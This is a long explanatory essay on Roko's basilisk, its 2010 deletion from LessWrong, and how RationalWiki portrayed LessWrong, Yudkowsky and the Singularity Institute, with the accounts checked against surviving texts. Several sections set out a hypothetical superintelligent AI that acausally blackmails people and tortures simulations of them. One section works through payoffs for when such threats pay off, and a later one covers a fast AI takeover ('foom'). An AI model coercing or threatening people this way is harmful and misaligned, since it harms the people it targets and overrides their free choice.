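# RationalWiki's portrayal of LessWrong and the spread of the Roko's basilisk story

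## The 2010 post, its deletion and the websites involved

Roko's basilisk is the argument that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who foresaw it and did not do all they could to help create it. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the blog's founder, deleted the post and banned the topic, a ban that lasted until October 2015. For several of those years the main public account was on RationalWiki, a skeptics' wiki whose editors write to mock as well as to inform. The story has since reached magazines, television and pop songs, and critics of LessWrong often cite it as evidence of what the site's members believe. Members reply that most of them rejected the argument, and that RationalWiki's editors misread both the post and the ban.

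### LessWrong, the Singularity Institute and RationalWiki in 2010

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009. Anyone with a few points of "karma", the score members earned from other readers' votes, could publish there without anyone else's approval. A list of posts from that summer, under *Singularity Summit 2010 Less Wrong Meetup*, includes a thread on the fan-fiction novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* with 703 comments, an essay called "Metaphilosophical Mysteries" with 266, and invitations to meet in Chicago or Madison. A week after Roko's post, the user cousin_it published "AI cooperation in practice", which drew 166 comments. Members also liked thought experiments with extreme stakes, and torture appeared in them so often that one member started a mock "monthly thread" for contrived torture scenarios.

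Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit, in 2000, at first to speed up the development of AI. He later grew worried about the risks, and by 2010 the Institute aimed to make superintelligent AI safe. It relied on donations, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). LessWrong members argued about its worth in the comments under Roko's *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* (2010), posted the day before his basilisk post. Supporters wrote that the Institute meant to build a safe AI and not just design one, that it hoped to employ at least ten full-time researchers, and that it also ran the Singularity Summit conferences. One skeptic asked what people would have thought of Einstein if he had set up a Relativity Foundation and spent ten years promoting a theory he had not yet published.

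RationalWiki began in 2007 as a reaction to Conservapedia, American conservatives' rival to Wikipedia. Its volunteers are politically progressive and skeptical of pseudoscience, and they write from what they call a "snarky point of view", while Wikipedia's editors aim for neutrality. RationalWiki had no part in the events of July 2010. Some months later, an anonymous editor added a few mocking lines about the deleted idea to its article on LessWrong, and those lines eventually grew into a separate article.

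### Roko's argument

The argument came out of a complaint about charity. Roko wrote in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* that markets pay people for being useful to strangers and charity does not. In his account, someone who gives heavily to an efficient cause takes money and time away from a few people nearby (a partner, children, friends), who notice and retaliate. The gift helps billions of others, but each by too little to notice. Roko thought this was hard on people who worried about existential risks, meaning events that could wipe out humanity or ruin its future for good, because their cause also looked weird. He cited psychological research on status and courtship, and reported that his own relations with his family had suffered and that the partner of someone "vitally important in the existential risks movement" had pressed that person to do less.

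The 2021 version of RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* gives a more dramatic account, in which partners threatened to leave donors who gave away too much of the couple's money. Roko's post contains no such threat.

On 23 July, Roko published a post titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". It started from Yudkowsky's plans for a Friendly AI, his term for a superintelligence that preserves human values. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), such an AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. He had described CEV as obsolete as early as 2004, but people were still discussing it as a current plan in 2010.

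Suppose someone builds this AI and it works. It could have saved more than 150,000 lives for each day sooner it arrived, according to the figure in *Roko's basilisk*. The AI would therefore have wanted to exist sooner, and larger donations to the people building it might have made that happen. But by the time it can act, the donors of 2010 have already given or kept their money. Punishing a stingy donor then would use up resources and change nothing. Roko needed a theory of choice in which the punishment could still have a purpose, and LessWrong's members had been discussing one.

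Timeless decision theory (TDT) is Yudkowsky's proposal that people should choose as if they were also determining the choice of every accurate copy or prediction of themselves. The usual illustration is Newcomb's paradox. A nearly perfect predictor sets out a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, which contains $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box and is otherwise empty. Causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice can cause, recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed. Players who reason this way get $1,000. A follower of TDT treats the choice and its prediction as a single decision, takes only the opaque box and gets $1 million.

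If that is right, two agents who can predict each other well enough can make a deal without ever communicating, even when one of them does not exist yet. LessWrong's members called this acausal trade. In the hostile version, acausal blackmail, the later agent has a policy of hurting the earlier one unless she complies, and she complies because she has worked out the policy in her head. Roko did not invent the idea, which *Roko's basilisk* traces to a March 2010 LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, another contributor, written after Yudkowsky had described TDT at a workshop of the Institute.

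Roko suggested that a CEV-based AI might turn out to be this kind of blackmailer. He wrote that it might have committed itself in advance to punishing every potential donor who knew about existential risks but "didn't give 100% of their disposable incomes" to the cause. According to *Roko's basilisk*, the AI would simulate donors to predict what they would do, then punish the simulations, so that the real donors would foresee this and give more. The donors might have been dead for centuries by then. The threat only works on people who regard an accurate copy of themselves as themselves, a view that Yudkowsky had defended on LessWrong.

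In Roko's scenario, people who had never heard of the problem would not be punished, and their future could be "a world of fun and plenty". The punishment was for people already trying to reduce existential risk, or perhaps, Roko guessed, only the least generous half of them. A donor could not escape it just by giving somewhat more, because someone who gives in response to a threat shows that threats work on him, which makes him a better target. Roko called this "nasty" and unjust in a way he thought typical of utilitarian reasoning.

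His escape route depended on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. According to *Roko's basilisk*, the donor buys a lottery ticket and firmly commits to giving any winnings to AI research. In some branch the ticket wins and the money goes to the research, which counts as keeping his side of the bargain. In all the other branches he loses only the price of the ticket, so he keeps his salary and presumably his relationship. A commenter asked Roko whether he was actually doing this, and he answered "sure".

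Roko gave the disaster he thought would follow from CEV as a reason to drop it, not as an appeal for money. When a commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring the Institute a mob with pitchforks than donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. He wanted the planners of Friendly AI to replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", meaning people like himself.

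### Yudkowsky's reply

Roko had mentioned that one person at the Institute already had "terrible nightmares" about the idea. Yudkowsky quoted the remark in a comment under the post and said that he did not usually talk like this but would make an exception. He wrote, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot," and then, in capitals, told Roko not to think "in sufficient detail" about superintelligences that might want to blackmail him. He said that thinking this way was the only thing that could give such an AI a motive to carry out its threats.

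There was an objection to Roko's argument in among the insults. Yudkowsky held that the obvious policy is to take part in every acausal trade that benefits both sides and to ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. Small numbers show why this would work. Say that punishing a donor costs the AI 1 unit of resources and that a donor's compliance is worth 10 units to it. The donor has a settled policy, either to yield to threats or to ignore them, and the AI can predict which. The AI's gains and losses are then:

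| | Donor yields to threats | Donor ignores threats |
|---|---|---|
| AI threatens and follows through | 10 | −1 |
| AI makes no threat | 0 | 0 |

If the AI threatens a donor who yields to threats, it gains 10 and never has to punish anybody. It loses 1 if it threatens a donor who ignores them, so an AI that can tell which sort of donor it faces won't threaten that one. Whether the AI makes a threat therefore depends on the donor's policy.

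The AI may also be unsure whether the donor will yield. If it puts the chance at *p*, a threat is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) to it, which is more than zero whenever *p* is above 1/11. Refusing only occasionally therefore does not protect anyone. An AI that put the chance at one in five would still gain 1.2 units on average. These values also partly explain the order not to think about blackmailers. A person who has never modeled the AI in detail cannot respond to its policy, and so is in the right-hand column without any effort.

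Yudkowsky admitted that he could not prove any of this. His reply referred to a "better worked-out version of TDT" that did not exist yet, and RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* criticizes his 120-page paper on the theory for putting off the formal statement. Another LessWrong member raised a harder problem, which was that they knew of no formal way to distinguish blackmail from other kinds of bargaining. Without one, a person cannot follow the rule of accepting all trades and refusing all threats. *Roko's basilisk* also records Yudkowsky's second objection, which did not depend on decision theory. He argued that one can just as reasonably imagine an opposing AI, so a donor who obeys the first AI might be punished by the second and has no grounds for thinking either is more likely.

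Yudkowsky said he took the post down because it could give people "horrible nightmares" and could give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail against anyone foolish enough to think about them in detail. He doubted that anyone that foolish knew enough detail for it to matter, and was not sure that he did himself. He explained that he had used capital letters because Roko had done something that might increase the motive of superintelligences to do "extremely evil things".

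People understandably came away from this comment with opposite impressions, because Yudkowsky treated the subject as dangerous but also explained how to make the threat worthless. He did not say plainly whether he thought Roko's own scenario, in which a Friendly AI tortures its lukewarm supporters, could happen. He later said he did not think so, but by then other people had already answered the question for him.

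### The deletion, the ban and Roko's departure

The post and its whole discussion were deleted within four hours, according to *Roko's basilisk*; no other account gives a time. In a notice left in their place, Yudkowsky wrote that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". He told members to stop discussing the topic and ended the notice with "KILLTHREAD", a command from SL4, an older mailing list. The deletion also removed the comments in which members had argued against Roko. RationalWiki's editors, who are mostly critical of LessWrong, describe those comments as an extensive refutation and regret their loss because readers frightened by the idea could no longer find them.

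The ban also covered later discussion. Moderators went through the site from time to time, leaving rows of "comment deleted". In December 2010, in the thread *Best career models for doing research?*, one member wondered why nobody had answered their comment about the post, then found that it was gone. They had asked in the comment to be warned if it crossed a line. Another member found it "kinda creepy" that people did not know when a moderator had censored them, though a third doubted that anyone had designed the software that way on purpose.

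Some members protested. One promised to email right-wing bloggers whenever a moderator censored a post, hoping to provoke harmful regulation and so make a catastrophe very slightly more likely. Yudkowsky did not give in. Another commenter, who had ties to the Institute, thought the deletion was clearly a mistake because it led more people to read and think about the idea. He did not expect it to happen again, and was willing to bet $500 against $50 that LessWrong would ban no other topic in the next 20 months, apart from cases such as spam and threats.

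According to *Roko's basilisk*, Roko deleted all his posts and comments when he left, though the text of his 22 July post is still online. He returned briefly that December in the thread *Best career models for doing research?* and sounded worn out. He wrote that he had spent five years on these questions and had gone to the Institute and to Oxford to learn more. He had learned that "most people are irrational, hypocritical and selfish" and that the future was "an impending train wreck". In another comment, which RationalWiki's editors quote, he wished he had never learned about any of the ideas that led to his post. He was frightened by at least some version of his own argument, and put the probability of the harm he had in mind at something like 1 in 500, which he did not consider very small.

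### The name

LessWrong members at first called Roko's post "the Forbidden Post". The word "basilisk" came from a comment on the original thread, in which the user jimrandomh compared Roko's idea to the images in David Langford's 1988 science fiction story "BLIT", which destroy the minds of people who look at them. Langford had borrowed the word from the serpent of European legend that kills with a glance. On LessWrong it came to mean an idea that harms whoever learns it. Such an idea is an extreme case of an information hazard, which is true or plausible information that can hurt the people who learn it or others. The earliest use of "Roko's basilisk" that RationalWiki's editors have found is by the user cousin_it in early 2011. They say the phrase did not start to trend on Google until late 2012.

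Roko deserves less credit for the basilisk than its name suggests. Somebody at the Institute was having the nightmares before he posted, and Roko's former roommate from Oxford later wrote that the post drew on "garbled versions" of the roommate's own research.

### The surviving texts, and who could cite them

*Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* and its comments can still be read in full on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong. The post of 23 July survives only in copies. Soon after the deletion, one LessWrong member announced that they had a backup of everything on the site, including deleted comments. According to the hostile blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, still holds the discussions.

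Most readers have seen Roko's text only as a single quoted paragraph. *Roko's basilisk* omits lines from the middle of that paragraph, including the one where Roko wrote that this was what CEV might do "if it were an acausal decision-maker". The rest of the paragraph still mentions CEV, but readers need that line to see that he was describing a flaw in one particular design. Yudkowsky's reply and his deletion notice also survive as quotations and screenshots. The reply often appears without its ending, where he explained why he removed the post.

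RationalWiki's editors accepted copies like these. Wikipedia is stricter and allows articles to cite only reliable sources, meaning published sources with some editorial oversight, such as newspapers, magazines and academic books. Forum posts, screenshots and other wikis mostly do not qualify, so Wikipedia's editors had to wait for journalists to write about the basilisk before they could have an article on it.

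The rule has a weakness that the cartoonist Randall Munroe named "citogenesis" in 2011. Someone adds an unsupported claim to a wiki, a journalist repeats it without checking, and an editor then cites the journalist's article as support. The claim now appears reliably sourced, and a reader who follows the citation will not find out that it started on a wiki.

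## How RationalWiki described LessWrong, the Singularity Institute and Yudkowsky

A LessWrong member called Tetronian started RationalWiki's article on LessWrong in May 2010, before Roko published his post. He later explained in a comment under the LessWrong joke page *Eliezer Yudkowsky Facts* that he had found the site "weird and unsettling rather than awesome". By March 2021, volunteers had expanded his article into a long one and written another about Yudkowsky. Both link to LessWrong often, so readers can check much of their content.

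### The snarky point of view

RationalWiki's *Neutral point of view* says neutrality is fine in its place, but some assertions are "so feeble or silly" that they provoke a snarky response. It adds that snark is "not a substitute for facts, reasoning, and sources", and that editors should give due weight to opposing opinions that are "valid and relevant". Its main objection to Wikipedia's neutrality is that it makes prose dry and humorless.

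The rule also covers original research and opinion, which RationalWiki's editors say they encourage in the article about their own site. They say there that they are not writing an encyclopedia. Wikipedia bans original research and does not state opinions in its own voice. A RationalWiki editor can read a LessWrong thread, decide what it shows about the people in it, and publish that conclusion, citing only the thread. Nobody has to approve it, because whichever editors take part make the decisions. The editors also disagree about whether "SPOV" stands for "Scientific Point of View (plus snark)" or "Snarky Point of View (plus science)".

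A commenter in the LessWrong thread *what are your thoughts on rational wiki* took the phrase as "an admission that documenting truth is not their primary aim". The written rule contradicts that, but the volunteers followed it unevenly in the articles on LessWrong and Yudkowsky.

### The article on LessWrong

The March 2021 version of RationalWiki's *LessWrong* article begins with a quotation from the writer Andrew Hickey, who at first thought LessWrong's members were interesting people with a few odd beliefs but came to think "this place needs to be burned down and the earth salted". In their own, calmer opening, the editors write that LessWrong at its best is "articulate, innovative, and thoughtful", but that it is also insular, heavy with jargon and attached to ideas that often conflict with science.

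RationalWiki's editors sort LessWrong's contents into the good, the meh and the bad. Under "the good" they recommend Yudkowsky's explanation of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and praise several of the site's ideas about thinking, such as the "ugh field", an instinctive distaste for difficult decisions. "The meh" is mostly about the Sequences, a series of essays by Yudkowsky that members treat as required reading although it is longer than *The Lord of the Rings*. The editors suggest reading the psychologist Daniel Kahneman or the physicist David Deutsch instead.

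"The bad" opens with the article's best-known line: "The good bits are not original and the original bits are not good." It says Yudkowsky took his explanations of cognitive biases "idea-for-idea" from Kahneman without acknowledging it.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the Singularity Institute, had conceded part of this. He wrote in *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* that the Sequences had few citations, partly because Yudkowsky preferred to work out much of philosophy on his own. He expected some readers to think the essays more original than they are as a result. He also thought readers would find LessWrong's views more parochial than they are, because the essays don't show how closely they agree with earlier academic work. RationalWiki's editors cite his post as evidence that members invent new words for old concepts. They leave out the close agreement, which is hard to reconcile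 with their own remark about ideas that conflict with science.

"Unacknowledged" is also too strong. Yudkowsky's essay on the conjunction fallacy, for example, cites Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky. The editors themselves mention Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, which covers much of the same ground and which Yudkowsky had not read when he finished the Sequences, so he evidently reached some of the ideas independently.

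The criticism of the original material is mainly about quantum physics. The editors write that Yudkowsky presents the many-worlds interpretation as if it were proven, and they are right, since he called it a "slam dunk". They explain only one alleged technical mistake, in a footnote, and their objection seems to be wrong. Yudkowsky had written that swapping two particles of the same kind leaves the configuration unchanged. The editors reply that this fails for fermions, the class that includes electrons, because the exclusion principle means that no two such particles can exist. The principle prevents two electrons from sharing one quantum state, not from both existing. Swapping them changes only the sign of the mathematical description, and no measurement can detect that change.

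Under "Contrarianism", the editors accuse members of looking down on academic philosophy and then reinventing it. Their example is "requiredism", supposedly LessWrong's name for compatibilism, the view that free will and determinism can both be true. They cite a single essay by Yudkowsky for this. They also think that members' habit of avoiding politics made Silicon Valley libertarianism the unspoken default and left room for neoreactionaries. They give the basilisk its own section, calling it "the most prominent criticism to be made of LessWrong". Between these criticisms are compliments that hostile readers rarely repeat. The editors say that members give an unusually large amount of attention to charity and sometimes visibly change their minds when they meet a good argument.

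### Donations, "eight lives" and GiveWell

The editors are harsher about the Institute's money. They report that Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave five-figure sums for several years, that the Institute lost $118,000 to theft in 2009, and that Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year. The report of the theft came from a LessWrong member's examination of the accounts, published on the site in 2011. The editors give no other salaries. Muehlhauser once said that he earned $48,000 for 60-hour weeks and that most of the staff had been earning $36,000 when he joined.

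Neither article includes a more famous number. In September 2013 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who had become a critic of the Institute, published the line "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" and attributed it to Anna Salamon. Salamon was a researcher at the Institute when she spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit. According to The New Atlantis, a magazine that covered the event, her talk was titled "How much it matters to know what matters: A back-of-the-envelope calculation". She told the audience that $100 of funding would save "something like 800 lives", and her slide showed the same number.

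Kruel's division is correct, and his critics could not fairly call the number a slip. Taken literally, it is an enormous claim that a million dollars would save eight million lives, which is worth as much as cutting the risk of everyone then alive dying by about 1 in 850. But Salamon did not say that the money had to go to the Institute. One LessWrong member argued that she was estimating the value of a good outcome from AI in general, and that the Institute was working on only one way to achieve it.

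She had also warned her listeners not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications and estimated figures. Muehlhauser complained that Kruel had left this out, but admitted that she had gone on to say "the bargain seems robust", and that a slower arrival of superintelligence might lower the figure only about tenfold. Muehlhauser said he definitely disagreed with her there. Salamon then agreed with him. She said the question looked more complicated than it had in 2009, her estimate was lower "though still high", and she would not call any particular calculation robust. Anyone who quotes the figure without a date leaves out that she later lost confidence in it.

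Calculations like this were one reason the charity evaluator GiveWell doubted the Institute. GiveWell (2010) had written that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. In 2012, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a full review on LessWrong, which RationalWiki's editors summarize in six points. These include the criticisms that the Institute argued poorly for its own work, relied on tiny probabilities of huge consequences, did not engage with mainstream AI research, and avoided testing its claims.

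They also report that Karnofsky thought donations would work against the Institute's goals, "approximately the worst thing you could say about a charity". That is close to what he wrote. He thought that, given the Institute's finances at the time, withholding money would probably serve its mission better than giving it. The editors do not mention that he and GiveWell took the danger from AI seriously all along, so a reader could easily conclude that he had dismissed the cause as well as the organization.

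The editors then add in brackets that Karnofsky "has since walked back his 2012 opinion", followed by a joke about effective altruists driving the remaining sensible people out of their movement. Their only reference is a Vox article from August 2015, which predates Karnofsky's 2016 explanation that he had come to see advanced AI as a much more serious risk. The editors deserve credit for updating the section, but it lists six of his criticisms without explaining why he reconsidered or which of the six he still held.

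### The article on Yudkowsky

RationalWiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* is ruder. It puts the word "research" in quotation marks in the heading on his AI work, captions a photograph of him "Yudkowsky's meat suit", and says he has "pretty much no accomplishments of any sort" apart from getting Thiel to give him money. A few paragraphs later it lists several accomplishments: a popular novel-length fan fiction that he finished, a large pile of blog posts, and "a surprisingly well-funded research organisation". It also says that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom referred to him 15 times in *Superintelligence* (2014) and spent nearly five pages on coherent extrapolated volition.

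Some of the evidence against Yudkowsky is solid. He never finished high school, has no formal training in AI, has released no AI code, and published most of his papers through his own institute. The editors point out that in 2015 his papers had only two citations in journals on JSTOR, a digital archive, but this is weaker evidence because AI researchers publish mainly in conference proceedings, which JSTOR mostly does not hold.

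The section "Genius or crank?" contains a clearer misreading. The editors quote Yudkowsky describing researchers at conferences on artificial general intelligence as "ordinary", and present this as his opinion of most PhDs compared with the people he spends time with. In the passage, he compares the conference-goers with John McCarthy and Peter Norvig, two of the best-known figures in mainstream AI, whom he ranks higher. He does then say that he is tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", a remark that supports the editors' charge of arrogance better than the one they quoted.

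RationalWiki describes Yudkowsky's central worry accurately enough. He thought intelligence alone would not make an AI care about people, so somebody has to work out how to build one that does. RationalWiki objects that he expected such a machine to run on decision theory or Bayesian logic, in forms no computer could handle, while real AI research was about learning from examples. It was right about learning but badly wrong about speed. The article still referred to "glacial progress in AI so far" in 2021, shortly before systems built by learning made that description absurd. The worry also does not depend on the method, since a learned system could be just as indifferent to people as a designed one.

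By far the most useful part covers Yudkowsky's long argument with the economist Robin Hanson, who used to share a blog with him. It explains where two informed people disagree, and the jokes do not get in the way. Their dispute was about "foom", the idea that one AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook everybody. The editors quote Hanson at length. He expected machines to become better than people at nearly every mental task eventually, but he could not believe that a single project, with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, would go within weeks from being weaker than one person to taking over the world.

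### The personality-cult charge

In their article on LessWrong, RationalWiki's editors repeat the accusation that it was a cult, but they add that "the appearance of a cult has faded" and complain instead about how alike the members are. Search engines at one point suggested "cult" as a related term for the site, so some members started writing "phyg", which is "cult" with each letter moved 13 places along the alphabet. LessWrong's own page on the subject, in a version edited by lesswronguser123 (2024), still uses the joke.

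The editors are more sarcastic in the article on Yudkowsky, where they suggest that he has acquired an "eeny weeny tiny bit of a personality cult" on LessWrong. As evidence they cite *Eliezer Yudkowsky Facts*, where members collected jokes modeled on those about the actor Chuck Norris. In a typical one, Yudkowsky's map is more accurate than the territory. In at least one about the deleted post, the whole world is something Yudkowsky imagined while considering whether to delete the post.

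One member added a photograph of Yudkowsky giving a talk, doctored so that the slide showed him at the far end of a scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky attached a note "for the clueless (i.e. RationalWiki)" explaining that the slide was not real, and said that RationalWiki was the only place he had seen anyone make that mistake. Tetronian had written on a RationalWiki discussion page that he had watched the talk and that Yudkowsky had meant the slide as a joke. His mistake was small, since he had misremembered where the joke came from but had not taken it for a boast.

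Members also worried about the impression the page gave. One thought it "lends credence to insinuations of personality cult and oversized ego" and wanted it moved to another site. There was some real deference to Yudkowsky on LessWrong. Kruel, who posted there as XiXiDu, defended the many-worlds interpretation in the same thread without having read the essays on it, partly because "Yudkowsky's judgement has a considerable weight here". Other members criticized him for it.

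Some evidence suggests that LessWrong was not a personality cult. Kruel had earned more than 1,700 karma points while criticizing both Yudkowsky and the Institute. A better example is Karnofsky's review attacking the Institute, which RationalWiki's editors record in their history of the site as the most popular post ever published on LessWrong. They don't mention it again when they discuss cults, though members of a personality cult don't usually vote an attack on their leader's organization to the top. The strongest evidence for the cult description is the ban on discussing the basilisk, but members openly complained about that too.

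### David Gerard and the change of tone

RationalWiki's early writing on LessWrong was friendlier in places and cruder in others. The main source on David Gerard, RationalWiki's leading contributor on the subject, is a long, critical profile in *Reliable Sources* by tracingwoodgrains, a self-described close onlooker with strong opinions about the matter. The profile quotes an early version of RationalWiki's LessWrong article, which described most of the site's posts as "very interesting" and Yudkowsky as "smart and clueful", but listed his personality cult as the bad part. Tracingwoodgrains credits Gerard with building that article. Tetronian, who started it, said that Gerard and others had since made it "significantly better".

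Gerard joined RationalWiki about a year after its founding, made more than 30,000 edits there, and became its system administrator. In October 2010 he joined LessWrong after a friend who was already a member suggested it. He wrote more than 3,000 comments there over the next few years, and tracingwoodgrains describes most of them as civil and earnest. He told RationalWiki's readers that LessWrong was their "teetotalling and disapproving older brother", and assured LessWrong's members that RationalWiki really loved them. At least two of the people writing RationalWiki's article on LessWrong, Gerard and Tetronian, were LessWrong members.

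Kruel quoted parts of the article in the comments under *Eliezer Yudkowsky Facts*, apparently in late 2010, and complained that it had "turned awful" since he last read it. His quotations can be compared with the text of March 2021:

| Subject | Late 2010 | March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's role | LessWrong is "dominated by" him | LessWrong is "based on the ideas of" Yudkowsky |
| Members' beliefs | Members "are expected to be on board with" transhumanism, the singularity and cryonics | "Many members" share Yudkowsky's interest in these subjects |
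| Disagreement | Descartes, Spinoza or Leibniz might not have "lasted a day" before downvotes buried them | It is "not uncommon" to see a member change their mind |

On these three points the later text is kinder and more accurate, but it is hostile elsewhere. Hickey's line about salting the earth has a retrieval date of December 2018, and the jibe about driving out sensible people cannot have been written before Karnofsky changed his mind. Over the years the editors toned down some sweeping statements about members and put angrier material around them, so the article did not simply go from admiring to hostile.

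Gerard did sour on LessWrong, as his comments from 2013 and 2014 show. In the summer of 2013 he was commiserating with another member about "the racists, sexists and Libertarians" on the site. By early 2014 he found "quite a lot of LW utterly offputting and repellent", and he stopped taking part regularly that year. From early 2013 he also worked heavily on RationalWiki's separate article on the basilisk. Tracingwoodgrains attributes his change in attitude to his disputes on Wikipedia and his alarm at the online far right. That may be right, but it is a guess about motive, and Gerard declined to comment for the profile. He already disliked LessWrong's jargon and its discussions of race and IQ when he was still on good terms with its members.

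### The 2012 argument over bias

In May 2012, LordSnow's post *RationalWiki's take on LW* (2012) linked to the article and asked what LessWrong's members thought. One member, Vladimir_M, called RationalWiki "a heavily ideological website". He said its writers assumed that mainstream academics were right about everything, and that the respectable center-left was right about politics, so they treated anyone who disagreed as a crackpot or an extremist. He granted that trusting academics worked well enough for physics. Gerard replied that he had not heard this complaint before. He suspected that the site only looked ideological to American libertarians, and he asked for examples, preferably from articles that RationalWiki's editors had rated bronze or better.

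Vladimir_M was right that RationalWiki had a political slant. Other members gave examples from its entries on George Bush and conservatism, and about three years later gjm, a center-left commenter, agreed that the site leaned that way. RationalWiki's editors have since acknowledged a "slight" center-left bias. Gerard's point about libertarians could explain why LessWrong's members noticed the slant more than others did, but it did not show that the slant was imaginary. Still, "heavily ideological" was an exaggeration because, as gjm said, the phrase suggests an extreme position, and RationalWiki's was moderate. Gjm added that perhaps a tenth of its articles had reached bronze, and that those might well be fairer than the rest.

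To avoid seeming to cherry-pick, Vladimir_M examined RationalWiki's article on pseudoscience, which was linked from the top of its main page. The article said that an idea never published in a peer-reviewed journal was safely "not science". He objected that journals had only widely required peer review since the Second World War, and that science had worked for centuries without it. Max Planck, for example, accepted Einstein's papers in 1905 on his own responsibility. Another member, JoshuaZ, replied that journals such as the Royal Society's had vetted papers long before the war, though often through their editors. But he agreed that the sentence went too far, since mathematicians and physicists rely on results that have only appeared as preprints. He suggested calling the lack of a peer-reviewed paper a warning sign. Vladimir_M clearly won this point. RationalWiki's editors applied the same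 standard to the Singularity Institute when they counted its journal articles. In both cases, a lack of peer-reviewed papers is better evidence of isolation than of error.

Vladimir_M's larger but less convincing accusation was that RationalWiki's writers could not imagine respected professors doing pseudoscience. Gerard had asked what was wrong with the positions in the articles, but Vladimir_M mostly described an omission from one article. His one concrete case was *The Bell Curve*, a disputed 1994 book on intelligence, class and race. He said the editors had listed it because they found its conclusions unacceptable, but offered no evidence that this was their reason. JoshuaZ noted that alternative medicine, a regular target of the site, has high status among parts of the American left. Vladimir_M answered that the editors would attack left-wing nonsense too, provided academics also opposed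 it. Gerard did not respond to the longer criticism. Readers voted heavily for Vladimir_M, whose three main comments scored between 43 and 53 points, while Gerard's two replies to him got 0 and 1.

Gerard advised LessWrong's members to stop caring. He linked to an earlier comment in which he had called RationalWiki "a silly wiki of no import in the wider world", read mostly by the people who wrote it. He thought they had noticed it only because hardly anyone else had written about LessWrong. His estimate of the readership was soon out of date, as RationalWiki had about 32,000 visitors a day by November 2012. If he was right that little else had been written about LessWrong, few of those visitors had another account to compare with RationalWiki's.

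## What RationalWiki's basilisk article claimed, checked against the record

A few months after the ban, an anonymous editor added the first lines about the basilisk to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor described an idea "so horrible, so utterly Cuthulian" that Yudkowsky kept deleting it to protect people's sanity, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." LessWrong's members later quoted the passage in their wiki's page on the affair, where they said the editor had inferred the belief from Yudkowsky's comments.

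*Roko's basilisk* says those lines brought RationalWiki's editors emails from distressed LessWrong readers. These readers asked the wiki for help because almost nobody else was writing about the idea and LessWrong's moderators did not allow discussion of it. The editors wrote this separate article in response. They link to one public request and describe the others as private, without saying how many there were. Their explanation is plausible, because the article has a long section of advice for worried readers, which would be odd in a page written only to mock. They don't say when they started it, but David Gerard was working on it heavily from early 2013. *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an Eruditorum Press piece by another critic of LessWrong, names him as the article's primary author.

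By March 2021 the article had 96 references. It opens with jokes and a definition, then covers the beliefs behind the argument, the events of July 2010 and how the threat is supposed to work. It then gives refutations, advice, and a list of basilisks in comics, games and television. The editors tell readers that much of it will make more sense if they replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". In the advice section the editors switch to LessWrong's vocabulary to reach the people they want to calm, and they are usually more careful there than in the introduction.

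### Who punishes whom

The editors correctly identify the AI as a Friendly one. Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI that used torture and blackmail was a contradiction, because both violate the human values such an AI is meant to preserve. On his view, an AI that tortured donors would be a failed attempt at a Friendly one. Roko worried that CEV might fail in this way.

The article's opening definition is wrong about who would be punished. It describes an AI that punishes people who did not help to create it, "including those who merely knew" that someone might. Roko's threat applied only to people who knew, as the editors explain a few paragraphs later. They also warn that reading their article is enough to put a person at risk. That is a fair extension of Roko's remark that donors who think about the punishment are more likely to be punished, though he was writing about people who already worked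 on existential risk or funded that work.

RationalWiki's article also calls the superintelligence "inevitable". Roko wrote only that it might punish people "if a positive singularity does occur", meaning if someone built a superintelligence and it turned out well. He cannot have thought this was certain, because he explained in a sentence the article leaves out of its quotation that the threat of punishment would make it more likely.

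LessWrong's members also described Roko's argument inexactly. They wrote on the Alignment Forum page that the AI would torture anyone who "imagined the agent" without working to create it. But in the paragraph that both wikis quote, Roko wrote about people who knew of existential risks, whether or not they had imagined any particular AI.

RationalWiki's article is least reliable on how the first readers reacted. It says, without a citation, that commenters found the reasoning so compelling that they expected extra punishment just for having read it. Later it describes the same comments as an "extensive refutation". Both reactions could have occurred in one thread, but readers who see only the first description will think the commenters agreed with Roko.

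### Bensinger's objection

Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong member who worked for MIRI, published a list of common misconceptions about the basilisk in October 2015, when LessWrong lifted the ban. He was not neutral, but readers can check his main points against the 2010 text.

Bensinger quoted RationalWiki's introduction as it then stood. The editors called the basilisk "a futurist version of Pascal's wager". Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers because the reward of heaven would far exceed the sacrifices of a pious life. The editors also called the basilisk "an argument used to try and suggest" that people should accept certain ideas about superintelligence, or even donate money, because of the possible punishments and rewards.

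Bensinger answered that Roko had argued for the opposite. Roko argued that if someone builds an AI based on CEV, it will punish half-hearted donors. RationalWiki's editors took him to be arguing that the AI was coming and would punish people, so they had better pay. But a person who believes that such an AI would punish donors may be arguing against building it.

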